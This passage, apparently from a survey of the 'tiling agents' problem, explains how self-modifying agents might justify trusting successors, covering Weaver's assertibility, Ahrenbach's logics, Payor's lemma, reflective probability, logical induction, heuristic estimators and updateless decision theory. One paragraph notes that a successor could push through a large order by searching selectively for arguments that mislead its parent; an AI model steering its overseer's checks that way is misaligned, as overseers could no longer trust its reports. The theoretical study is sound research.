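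Weaver adds this predicate to a system S that contains arithmetic, along with an axiom that S's other axioms are assertible. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, by checking that each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to an assertible sentence. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system proves □A → ■A and never □A → A. If S is sound, the enlarged system proves no false sentence of arithmetic and doesn't prove any such sentence assertible.

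An agent can act on this result if it follows Weaver's box rule, under which ■A licenses whatever A licenses. When the assistant reports its proof, the agent infers ■Fits(300) and places the order. The agent can now also infer ■A from "A or □A". If every instance of a rule is provable, every instance is assertible, and so is the rule.

A successor that acts for itself is harder to justify building, because the parent must approve all its decisions in advance. Weaver suggests restricting the successor to thinking, which reduces the problem to that of the assistant. To let it act, he adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each 1 greater than the next. Parent M₁ may act if it can prove that the action makes its goal G assertible κ₁ times over. G is assertible twice over when "G is assertible" is itself assertible, and so on. Its successor M₂ needs a proof that G is assertible κ₂ times over. M₁ knows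 that M₂ will have such a proof and that whatever M₂ proves is assertible. This makes G assertible κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ times over, so M₁ may build M₂. M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way, and all of them use the same system.

Ordinary whole numbers can't keep falling by 1 forever, but Weaver's axioms for constants that do are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and any finite number of them can be satisfied. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He admits that the system is nonstandard, but doubts that the problem as currently posed has a standard solution. He assumes without proof that his results about assertibility carry over to the system with these constants.

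In *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* (2014), a forum contributor called Squark objected that Weaver's agents are deluded, because they take the κ's to be ordinary finite numbers and so expect the chain of successors to end. Squark's own variant of Fallenstein's construction had the same flaw. Squark tried to repair it by letting κ stand for an ordinal instead of a whole number, but this failed because the proof has to subtract 1 from κ, and some ordinals, such as the first infinite one, have no predecessor. Soares replied by defending Fallenstein's original version, whose agents never discover anything about κ and can always build another successor. That is a good defence of their ability to continue, but these agents still care only about the first κ steps.

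### Knowledge without introspection

Löb's theorem applies not just to proof but to any notion that satisfies the derivability conditions, and standard accounts of knowledge and belief satisfy them. In *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves*, the logician Raymond Smullyan had already pointed out the parallel between a reasoner who believes sentences and a system that proves them. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) applies this parallel to the logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents.

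In these logics, Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". They assume that the agent knows or believes every theorem and can combine an implication with its premise. These assumptions correspond to D1 and D2, respectively. Many also assume positive introspection, the principle that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. This corresponds to D3. If the agent can also consider self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem follows.

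In S4, the logic the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge, this means that the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones. S4 includes the Truth axiom, Kφ → φ, because nobody can know something false. Since the agent knows every theorem, it knows Kφ → φ for every φ, and by Löb's theorem it then knows φ. The more common logic S5 adds negative introspection, which says that an agent who does not know something knows that it doesn't. Positive introspection follows from that and the Truth axiom, so S5 fails in the same way.

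Under KD45, the standard logic of belief, an agent can have false beliefs but not contradictory ones. The agent therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, it is true", since the condition is never met. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent does believe a contradiction, which KD45 rules out.

Ahrenbach argues against protecting these logics by banning self-referring sentences, since people understand such sentences and the logics often include some already. Common knowledge of φ, for instance, has a self-referring definition, roughly "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". He also keeps the Truth axiom, because he thinks dropping it would break with the whole history of Western epistemology.

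Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics drop positive and negative introspection for both knowledge and belief. They keep the Truth axiom, the ban on contradictory beliefs and the principle that agents believe what they know. The stronger logic adds an axiom called Reasonable Belief, under which an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The weaker one requires only that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the more demanding rule that agents believe they know everything they believe, because it would bring back positive introspection for belief. In both logics he can construct situations where Löb's theorem is false.

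The knowledge half of these logics avoids Löb's theorem but still leads to a contradiction. Let λ be the statement that the agent does not know λ. If the agent knew λ, then by the Truth axiom λ would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know λ, which is what λ states, so the logic has proved λ. Since the agent knows every theorem, it also knows λ. This argument, often called the knower paradox, does not use introspection. The contradiction closely resembles the one that made Weaver give up release. The belief half escapes the argument because beliefs may be false.

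The repair would also be hard to apply to the stock agent, because D3 is a fact about proof in arithmetic that a designer can't simply leave out. Ahrenbach intends his logics to complement work on provability by describing agents with limited information about the outside world. They may describe a forgetful shopkeeper better than S5 does, but he does not use them to approve a successor.

### Proving that a proof will exist

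The simplest repair keeps T unchanged and changes what counts as a good successor. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a toy problem in which someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a program Y as its successor. The designer wants every program in any chain of successors to accept the chocolate.

Payor first calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. His first bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y when T proves that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it would need T to prove

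for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

To accept its copy, the first bot needs a proof in T that any program T proves to be good is good. Some programs refuse chocolate, and T can prove that they are not good. If T had the proof the bot needs, it would follow in T that T does not prove the falsehood that one of these programs is good. T would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is consistent, so the first bot cannot accept its copy.

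Payor then replaces "good" with a weaker notion, "good*". A program is good* if it takes the chocolate and T *proves* that every successor it accepts is good*. The definition is circular, but "good*" occurs in it only inside a statement about provability, so the method that produced Löb's sentence L also works here. The new bot accepts Y when □good*(Y), and it is good* if

for every Y, □good*(Y) → □good*(Y).

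This is trivially true, so T proves that the new bot is good*, and the bot accepts its own copy. It also accepts every successor that the first bot accepted.

The bot proves only that its successor will have a proof that each of its own successors is good*, not that those later programs will take the chocolate. Someone who trusts T can conclude that they will. The first program takes the chocolate, and T proves that the next one is good*. If T is sound, the next program is good* and takes the chocolate too, and the same reasoning applies to each program after it. The bot itself cannot make this argument, because it can't prove that T is sound. The repair therefore suits designers who already trust T and want an agent that will carry on their design, but it gives the agent no new reason to trust T.

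Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had tried a similar condition, which let an agent take an action if it was safe *or* if the agent could prove that the action met this same condition. By Löb's theorem, every action meets that condition, including unsafe ones such as an order for 900 crates. Payor's definition avoids this problem because it joins its two requirements with "and", so refusing chocolate is enough to disqualify a program.

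A circular definition like Payor's usually has many solutions, but Löb's theorem makes all the solutions to this one provably equivalent. One commenter had objected that the bot might trust its copies but not bots that used a different solution, and withdrew the objection for this reason. Payor points out a more serious limitation, which is that the bot rejects a more roundabout program that accepts Y when T proves that T proves that Y is good*. To approve it, T would have to remove one layer of "T proves", and by Löb's theorem it can't do that in general. Payor calls the method brittle and says that somebody proposed the idea 13 years earlier. He would like a general theory of self-knowledge that produces such adjustments without anyone designing them by hand.

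Payor also has a lemma about self-trust, which Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains with a group of people deciding whether to cooperate. The tiling result does not need it. The lemma says:

If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that the group cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma then implies that if a group provably cooperates whenever it can verify its own trustworthiness, it does cooperate. Each line of the proof is a theorem of T.

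1. x → (□x → x), which holds whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one uses neither D3 nor a specially constructed self-referring sentence. The lemma therefore holds in many logics where Löb's theorem fails, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out. But it does not let an agent trust its proofs in general, because someone has to make line 3 hold for a particular x, for example by building agents that cooperate on that condition.

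For ordinary provability, Payor's lemma is no stronger than Löb's theorem. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski explains that Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so the two results have equivalent assumptions. He sees more promise in the lemma for agents that reason with probabilities. Agents that use Löb's theorem to cooperate can fail to do so because one has a stronger proof system, even if both are confident that both systems are sound.

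| Repair | Assumption | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's chain | Each system trusts the next, on a condition it can check only case by case | An endless chain in which every system trusts the same base theory | The systems prove that ZF is inconsistent |
| Fallenstein's κ | Proofs stay reliable for an unknown number of steps | Every generation uses the same system | Goals cover only the next κ steps, and κ has no clear meaning |
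| Weaver's assertibility | The base system is sound, and "assertible" does not imply "true" | The agent can act on an assistant's theorems and, with nonstandard constants, approve successors that act | The agent proves that its goal is assertible, not that it will achieve it |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Agents may not know what they know | Löb's theorem no longer follows | The knower paradox remains, and proof in arithmetic does not fit the rules |
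| Payor's bot | A proof that later proofs will exist is enough | The bot accepts its own copy and everything the first bot accepted | Only an outsider can infer real safety, and the bot rejects some harmless variants |

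## Does reasoning in probabilities remove the obstacle?

With each of those repairs, the agent still acts on proofs. An agent that requires only that its successor's conclusions be probable may not need these repairs, because the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for probabilities below one. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong showed where it fails by replacing "A is provable" with "A has probability at least 1 − a", for some small a such as 0.01, and checking whether the derivability conditions still held.

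D1 and D2 still hold with small changes. If the system proves a statement, it can also show that the statement has a probability as close to 1 as one likes. If it gives A → B a probability of at least 0.99 and A a probability of at least 0.98, then B gets at least 0.97. D3 is weakened more, because a system can confirm its own probabilities only approximately. If L has a probability of at least 0.995, the system can be almost certain that this probability is at least 0.99, but always with some margin between the two numbers.

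That margin blocks Löb's proof. The proof now uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L has probability at least 0.99, then A". The same steps as before show that A is true if L has probability at least 0.995, or at least any other number above 0.99. But proving L requires showing this for 0.99 itself. The argument can't do that, so it proves neither L nor A.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. A reasonable probabilistic system proves that 0 is not 1, so it can show that 0 = 1 has a probability below 0.01. It therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If the theorem held, the system would also have to prove 0 = 1. A consistent T cannot prove the corresponding sentence, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".

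The theorem's failure also has a drawback. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that some results about how proof-based agents cooperate depend on Löb's theorem and don't carry over directly. More importantly for the stock agent, Armstrong's argument assumes that suitable probabilities exist. Someone still has to find a way to assign probabilities to sentences that may mention those same probabilities.

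### A probability function that describes itself

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate, because it could then express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial way round this by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their language contains a symbol P for the probabilities the reasoner itself assigns. These probabilities must be coherent, meaning they come from a weighting of the logically possible worlds in which T's axioms hold. P(φ) is the total weight of the worlds where φ is true.

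A reasoner cannot know its own probabilities exactly, though ideally it would. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) shows this with an example. Let G be the statement "you assign this statement a probability less than 30 per cent". No probability for G works if the reasoner knows what that probability is. If it knows that it gives G less than 30 per cent, then it knows that G is true and should give it 100 per cent. If it knows that it gives G 30 per cent or more, then it knows that G is false and should give it 0.

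Christiano and his co-authors therefore ask for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, but it can't be a single number. This lets the reasoner give G a probability of exactly 30 per cent. It is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but the principle doesn't require it to know whether P(G) is below 0.3. It can give a 30 per cent chance to P(G) being slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance to P(G) being 0.3 or slightly above. Since G is true only in the first case, its probability is 30 per cent.

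That settles one sentence, but P has to satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, including sentences about each other's probabilities. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* outlines a fixed-point proof that such a P exists.

1. Take any coherent assignment Q that gives T's axioms probability 1, and list every true statement of the form "a < Q(φ) < b".
2. Rewrite the list with the symbol P in place of Q, and collect all the coherent assignments that are certain of everything on it. Call this collection f(Q).
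3. Find a Q that belongs to its own f(Q). It is certain of a list that describes Q correctly, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that step 3 succeeds if f meets certain conditions, one of which rules out sudden jumps. G shows why the open intervals matter. If Q(G) is 0.2, every assignment in f(Q) gives G probability 1, and if Q(G) is 0.4, they all give it 0. If Q(G) is exactly 0.3, the list doesn't settle G, so f(Q) contains assignments with every value from 0 to 1, including the fixed point, 0.3. If the list had included exact values, f would have jumped from 1 to 0 without a fixed point.

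Kakutani's theorem shows that P exists but doesn't give a way to compute it, and no such way exists. A coherent P assigns probability 1 to every theorem of T and probability 0 to every sentence that T refutes. A program that computed P even roughly could tell these two groups apart, which no program can do for all the sentences of arithmetic.

### What the reasoner still gets wrong

P satisfies the reflection principle, but the reasoner can't be certain of the general statement that it does, because this would lead to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this result by showing that the reasoner can't give any positive probability to the combined claim that P is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle. However, some assignments satisfy a similar principle for expected values instead of probabilities,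 and also assign certainty to the statement that they do.

The small uncertainty about exact values also has an odd effect on the reasoner's beliefs about arithmetic. Let H be "P(H) is less than 1". If P(H) were less than 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore of H, which would make P(H) equal to 1. P(H) must therefore be 1, so the reasoner is certain that P(H) is below 1. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that P(H) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on without end. No ordinary number is below 1 and above all of these. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this sentence H to prove that such a reasoner gives probability zero to every set of theories that describe the ordinary numbers. Herreshoff's agents were similarly mistaken in being sure that set theory is inconsistent.

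A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a decision that this reasoner can get wrong. Let G now be "P(G) is less than 0.1", so that P assigns G a probability of 10 per cent. Option A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, while option B always yields 5. A should be worth 9 on average. Yet for some P that meets all the requirements, the agent takes B. It is certain that it will take B, and conditional on taking A, it considers G more likely than not. A therefore looks worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, as it expected. The reflection principle doesn't constrain beliefs about actions that the agent is certain not to take. This is a serious gap for an agent that must compare rewrites it will make with rewrites it won't.

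Yudkowsky did not think the result had removed the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would require a version of the theory that a program could run and a demonstration of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

### Beliefs as market prices

A coherent reasoner is a poor model of the stock agent because it is already certain of everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, including the 87,653rd digit of π. It would also have known from the start the results of the forecasting calculations that the stock agent was too slow to finish.

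*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes reasoners that begin uncertain about such facts and improve by thinking. On each day n, a reasoner gives every sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), which is also the price, between $0 and $1, at which it will buy or sell shares in φ. A share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, an ordinary theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

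A trader is a rule that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed amount. A value is possible if it is consistent with what the prover has established so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

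Suppose a new true sentence comes up every day, and the prover confirms it 100 days later. If the reasoner prices every new sentence at 60 cents, a trader can buy one share a day. At most 100 shares await proof at any time, so the trader never risks more than $60. Each confirmed share earns it 40 cents, so its profit grows without limit. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner must let the price of new sentences approach $1, and so comes to believe them well before the prover reaches them.

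An algorithm in *Logical Induction* meets this criterion. Any single trader has some prices at which it makes no trades. Each day, the algorithm merges a growing number of traders into one "supertrader" and picks prices at which the supertrader doesn't trade. Unlike Christiano's P, these prices are computable, but they become fully coherent only in the limit. Liar-type sentences cause no problem. If each day's sentence means "my price today is below 30 cents", the prices of these sentences approach 30 cents, the same answer that Christiano's reasoner gives.

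### Trust in later prices

A self-modifying agent also needs to know what to make of its own later beliefs. Let f(n) be some day after day n, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices of day n. For any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can list, a logical inductor satisfies

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)],

where ≈ means that the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's price roughly equals the average price that the reasoner expects later.

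*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, explains that this condition is weaker than trust. Suppose a reasoner expects to learn whether φ is true and then to give it a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50 per cent today, it also expects its later probability to average 50 per cent, so it meets the condition even though it does not trust its later self.

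A better test is whether the reasoner would be guided by its later price if it could learn it today:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately.

A good reasoner fails this test on one kind of sentence. Let χ be "my later price is below p". If the reasoner learned that the later price of χ will be above p, it should conclude that χ is false. The self-trust theorem deals with this by blurring the news about the later price. Let Ind(x > p) be 0 when x is at most p, 1 when x is at least p + δ for some small δ, and let it rise in a straight line in between. Then

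Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p · Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)].

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose the reasoner thinks the later price is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.40, and take p = 0.9 and δ = 0.02. Ind is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The left-hand side is the probability that φ is true and the later price is 0.95. If this is at least 0.45, then the probability of φ given a later price of 0.95 is at least 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The insane reasoner fails this condition because its left-hand side is 0.

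This comes close to the premise that the parent in the cold store lacked, with high confidence in place of proof: whatever the later self considers at least 90 per cent likely is about that likely. The earlier and later reasoners use the same method, so trust doesn't drop a level with each generation as it did from T₇ to T₀. If the axioms of the prover that a logical inductor relies on are consistent, the inductor comes to assign high probability to there being no contradiction within any time limit that a program can compute. But it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent, because its probabilities approach 1 only for sentences that the axioms prove, and consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

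These results describe only the long run. On a given day the shortfall may be large, and nobody has a useful bound on how fast it shrinks. One could replace the first million days of prices with random numbers and still have a logical inductor, since a trader can win only a finite amount in that time. A stock agent that has to decide on day 400 whether to install a new forecaster therefore has no guarantee for that day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources and cannot choose which questions to think about. They also leave open whether it has sensible beliefs about situations that cannot occur, which was the weak point of Christiano's reasoner in the choice between A and B. The theorem also covers only beliefs, while tiling depends on how the agent chooses as well.

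### Deferring to a future self

Philosophers had studied a similar condition long before this. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person defers to their own future probabilities:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

The principle suits ordinary learning. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should believe it today.

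Van Fraassen's principle works badly for people who expect to become irrational. Suppose a woman at a party thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she could drive home safely at midnight, but knows that by then, after several drinks, she will put the chance at 95 per cent. Under the principle, she should be 95 per cent confident now, which is absurd. Forgetting causes a similar problem without any irrationality. Someone who is certain today of what they had for dinner can expect to be unsure in a year, but that is no reason to doubt it now.

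Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Early in the evening, a bookmaker pays the woman 20 cents for a ticket that obliges her to pay $1 if she could drive safely at midnight. At midnight he sells her an identical ticket for 95 cents. The tickets cancel out, so she has lost 75 cents whether or not she could drive safely. But the loss shows only that her two selves disagree, not that the sober one should defer to the other. Since she doesn't trust her later self, she would do better to give a friend her purse along with her car keys, so that she can't buy the second ticket.

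Logical inductors avoid the counterexample because their later prices by definition come from the same unexploitable process as their earlier ones. A self-modifying agent can't assume that its later forecasts will come from the same process. Installing a bad forecaster could affect it much as drink affects the woman at the party, and it has to judge whether a particular rewrite would do this.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism is more selective about which future beliefs deserve deference. Demski considers it more or less the same insight he drew from logical induction. On the usual Bayesian account, a reasoner changes its beliefs only by becoming certain of some observation and then conditioning on it. Jeffrey denied that learning always works this way, since someone who sees cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain of anything.

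Jeffrey's rule for such cases takes the new probabilities as given and computes what follows from them. Suppose a blurred camera view of a crate raises the stock agent's probability that it contains bread from 0.3 to 0.8. The agent thinks a crate of bread has a 0.5 chance of spoiling by tomorrow, and any other crate a 0.1 chance. Its probability of spoilage then rises from 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The rule does not explain why the first probability should have risen to 0.8. Radical probabilists accept that no general formula will explain this, which also leaves room for beliefs that change because the reasoner has thought for longer.

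A defender of the usual account can fairly reply that, for a camera, a clear boundary between evidence and reasoning is good engineering. If the camera delivers definite readings, a designer can work out in advance what each one should mean. The same approach doesn't help with a logical inductor, because its prices can change on a day when it has observed nothing that bears on the question.

If any change of belief is allowed, the agent needs some way to tell learning from drunkenness. In "Radical Probabilism", Demski has the agent defer only to the outputs of a process that it judges sound:

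P_now(A | a process judged sound gives A probability r) = r.

The woman at the party can now defer to the beliefs she will have tomorrow morning and ignore those she will have at midnight. The agent can also treat a successor, or somebody else's forecaster, the same way as its own future self. This seems to be the right form for the principle, but most of the difficulty now lies in deciding what counts as "sound". The agent has to judge that with its present beliefs, and Lewis's sequence of λ values shows how this can go wrong.

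### Arguments the agent has not seen

Logical inductors learn to trust a kind of reasoning from its track record. Another approach is to build the agent so that it revises its estimates in response to arguments, including arguments that it knows about but hasn't read. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study heuristic estimators in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict on a claim without a valid proof, a heuristic estimator always gives a best guess about a quantity X based on the arguments it has received, and revises the guess when it receives more.

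These arguments treat two things as independent until someone finds a connection. Between 10,000 and 10,100, a number has very roughly a 1 in 10 chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 are independent, both are prime about 1 time in 100, so we would expect about one such pair in that range. The same reasoning gives the same answer for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and so not prime. A good estimator would drop its first estimate as soon as it was given this fact.

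Christiano and colleagues suggest that an estimator could trust its own reasoning even when it hasn't seen the details. If it receives an argument that there *exists* an argument that X is large, it could treat this as a prima facie reason to think that X is large, meaning a reason that counts unless something else outweighs it. In the cold store, the parent reads the successor's code and learns that the successor places an order only if it has a good argument that the order fits. The parent can then expect the orders to fit without seeing the arguments.

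Löb's theorem does not seem to apply because the estimator need not give a high probability to the sentence "if an argument for A exists, then A". Instead, it tends to raise its estimate for A when it learns that an argument exists. If it later finds a good argument against A, it can drop the conclusion without contradicting itself.

The habit could even lead an estimator to believe that its own axioms are consistent. ZFC, the standard set theory, has infinitely many axioms. It can prove that any finite group of them is consistent, and it can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite group. It cannot derive from this that all its axioms together are consistent, just as T in Weaver's example could not derive the general rule from "every instance is provable". An estimator that finds the existence of an argument persuasive could conclude that each group is almost certainly consistent,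 and then that ZFC is too.

The existence of an argument may be very weak evidence. Christiano and colleagues show that even a valid argument can make an ideal reasoner's estimate less accurate. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with nothing known about any of them, so that the best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the new estimate is further from the truth. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead the reasoner this way. A successor that wants to place a large order could do the same by searching until it finds an argument for the order, so the parent would need to know how the successor searched as well as what it found.

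The proposal also can't be tested yet. It lists six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six. They describe their remarks on self-trust as speculation until someone has a clearer idea of how an estimator would work.

In 2024 Christiano, Neyman and Xu, with Jacob Hilton and Andrea Lincoln, argued in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One property they propose is that its current estimate should equal its prediction of the estimate it would give after seeing more arguments, much as a logical inductor's price matches its expected later price. The insane reasoner would also pass that test. A second property, that an estimator's errors should be uncorrelated with its estimates,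 would rule out the insane reasoner, because its errors depend entirely on its estimates. They found it hard to establish whether a given estimator has either property.

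## When does an expected-utility maximiser see no gain in rewriting itself?

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not trust its later choices. Even when its later self has the same goals and is right about everything it has seen, the agent may want to restrict what that self can choose.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows all this. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

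½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Once the agent has seen heads, however, paying costs it $10 and gains it nothing. Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action with the best expected effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the action that would be the best news. Both take the coin's result as given, so both refuse. An agent that follows either theory and hears about the game in advance can foresee that it will refuse. If it can rewrite itself before Omega makes its prediction, it should give up to $45 for a rewrite that makes it pay. The rewrite doesn't change its goals, since it still wants money afterwards.

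The stock agent could have the same problem with a supplier. It threatens to cancel the contract after the next late delivery, but when the delivery is late, finding a new supplier costs more than keeping the current one. A CDT or EDT agent keeps the supplier, and a supplier who knows this can ignore the threat. Demski and colleagues observe that such agents might wish they could make credible threats to enforce their contracts.

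Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, removes the motive for the rewrite. The agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything, so it pays Omega without having to bind itself first. Demski and colleagues compare this to a utilitarian's concern for everyone's welfare, applied to the agent's possible selves, since the self that sees heads gives up $10 to benefit the self that sees tails.

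### Is it rational to pay?

Someone who has just seen heads may not find this convincing, because they can no longer get the $100. Some philosophers say that UDT and its rivals answer different questions. UDT identifies the best policy, while CDT or EDT identifies the best action in the agent's actual situation. On this view, it can be right to become the sort of agent that pays even though paying is wrong.

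These questions are hard to keep apart for an agent that can rewrite itself, because adopting a policy is one of its possible actions. Before the toss, an agent that always takes the best action according to CDT will install the policy of paying, and from then on it no longer follows CDT. *Seeking Collaborators*, an invitation to join Demski's research on tiling, calls tiling "a rather severe requirement for decision theories" and uses it to rule out theories that might otherwise seem good.

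A designer also has a reason to look beyond the single action, because the decision rule has to cover the whole game, including the case where the coin lands tails and Omega only imagines the rule at work. Someone giving advice can start from a person who has already seen heads. Agents whose rule is to pay earn an average of $45 a game, while those whose rule is to refuse earn nothing.

The best defence of refusing to pay is that an agent may care only about money in the real world, not about what might have happened. The self that sees heads and the self that sees tails then have different goals, and paying helps one at the expense of the other. Paying to bind a later self looks like a defect because an agent's choices normally serve a shared purpose. Here they don't, so the agent can refuse without working against itself. UDT assumes that the agent cares about both possibilities in proportion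 to their prior probabilities, but the mathematics doesn't require this.

### One choice at a time, or the whole policy at once

A policy π assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Let π\* be the agent's own policy, u its utility, and E an expected value calculated from its prior. Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, picks one action at a time:

on observing o, take the action a with the highest E(u | π\*(o) = a).

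The condition "π\*(o) = a" means "I do a when I observe o". The agent uses its prior even after it has observed o, which makes the rule updateless.

This version can coordinate badly with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. On its second turn, it gives some probability q to having pressed red on the first. If its choice now doesn't affect that estimate, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so red is better when q is above 2/3. An agent that is confident it will press red both times therefore does so, and gets $5 instead of $10.

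This agent has a good reason to rewrite itself. If it could press green on its first turn and commit itself to pressing green on its second, it would be sure of $10.

In 2010 Dai corrected the fault with UDT 1.1, which picks the whole policy at once:

follow the policy π with the highest E(u | π\* = π).

The four policies for the buttons are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and UDT 1.1 picks the $10 policy, which is green both times. UDT 1.0 would also have got this right if the two turns had looked identical to the agent, because it would then have chosen a single response for both.

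### Fair environments

No agent can tile in every environment. If somebody fines every agent that hasn't rewritten itself, a sensible agent will rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is fair, which roughly means an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. For example, a fair environment can penalize an agent for walking east, because it could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

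To state this exactly, they treat a self-modification as an action that fixes what the agent will do on some other observations. Each such action has an ordinary look-alike, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. By replacing self-modifications with their look-alikes and writing the fixed actions into the policy directly, one gets the effective policy eff(π), which behaves just like π from the outside but never modifies itself. Their first assumption is Policy Fairness:

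if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π\* = π₁) = E(u | π\* = π₂).

Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself (Theorem 1). This is because any self-modifying policy π has the same effective policy as eff(π), which contains no self-modification, so the two are equally good.

The theorem allows the agent to be indifferent to rewriting itself, so it might do so if this doesn't reduce its expected utility. Even a small reduction would make it leave itself alone. Policy Fairness also removes one of the most common reasons for a rewrite, which is to run faster. The agent already finds the best policy and only its behaviour matters, so a faster processor would gain it nothing.

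Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in a single calculation and so has no later self to trust. If the stock agent might receive any of 100 sales reports and can choose from ten order sizes, UDT 1.1 has to compare 10¹⁰⁰ policies. UDT 1.0 compares ten orders when a report arrives and can be unsure what it would do with the other 99, which fits the Vingean principle much better.

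A theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude cases like the buttons. Theorem 2 does so with a second assumption, Policy Coordination. If a policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then on every observation o, the action π(o) must look at least as good as the agent's actual action:

if E(u | π\* = π) ≥ E(u | π\* = actual policy), then E(u | π\*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π\*(o) = actual action).

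The button agent violates this at q = 0.8. Pressing green twice is worth $10 and its actual policy is worth only $5, but on its second turn green looks worse to the agent than red.

Given both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did on some observation o. Its actual policy would then contain that action. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of that policy is just as good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that the ordinary action this version takes on o looks at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

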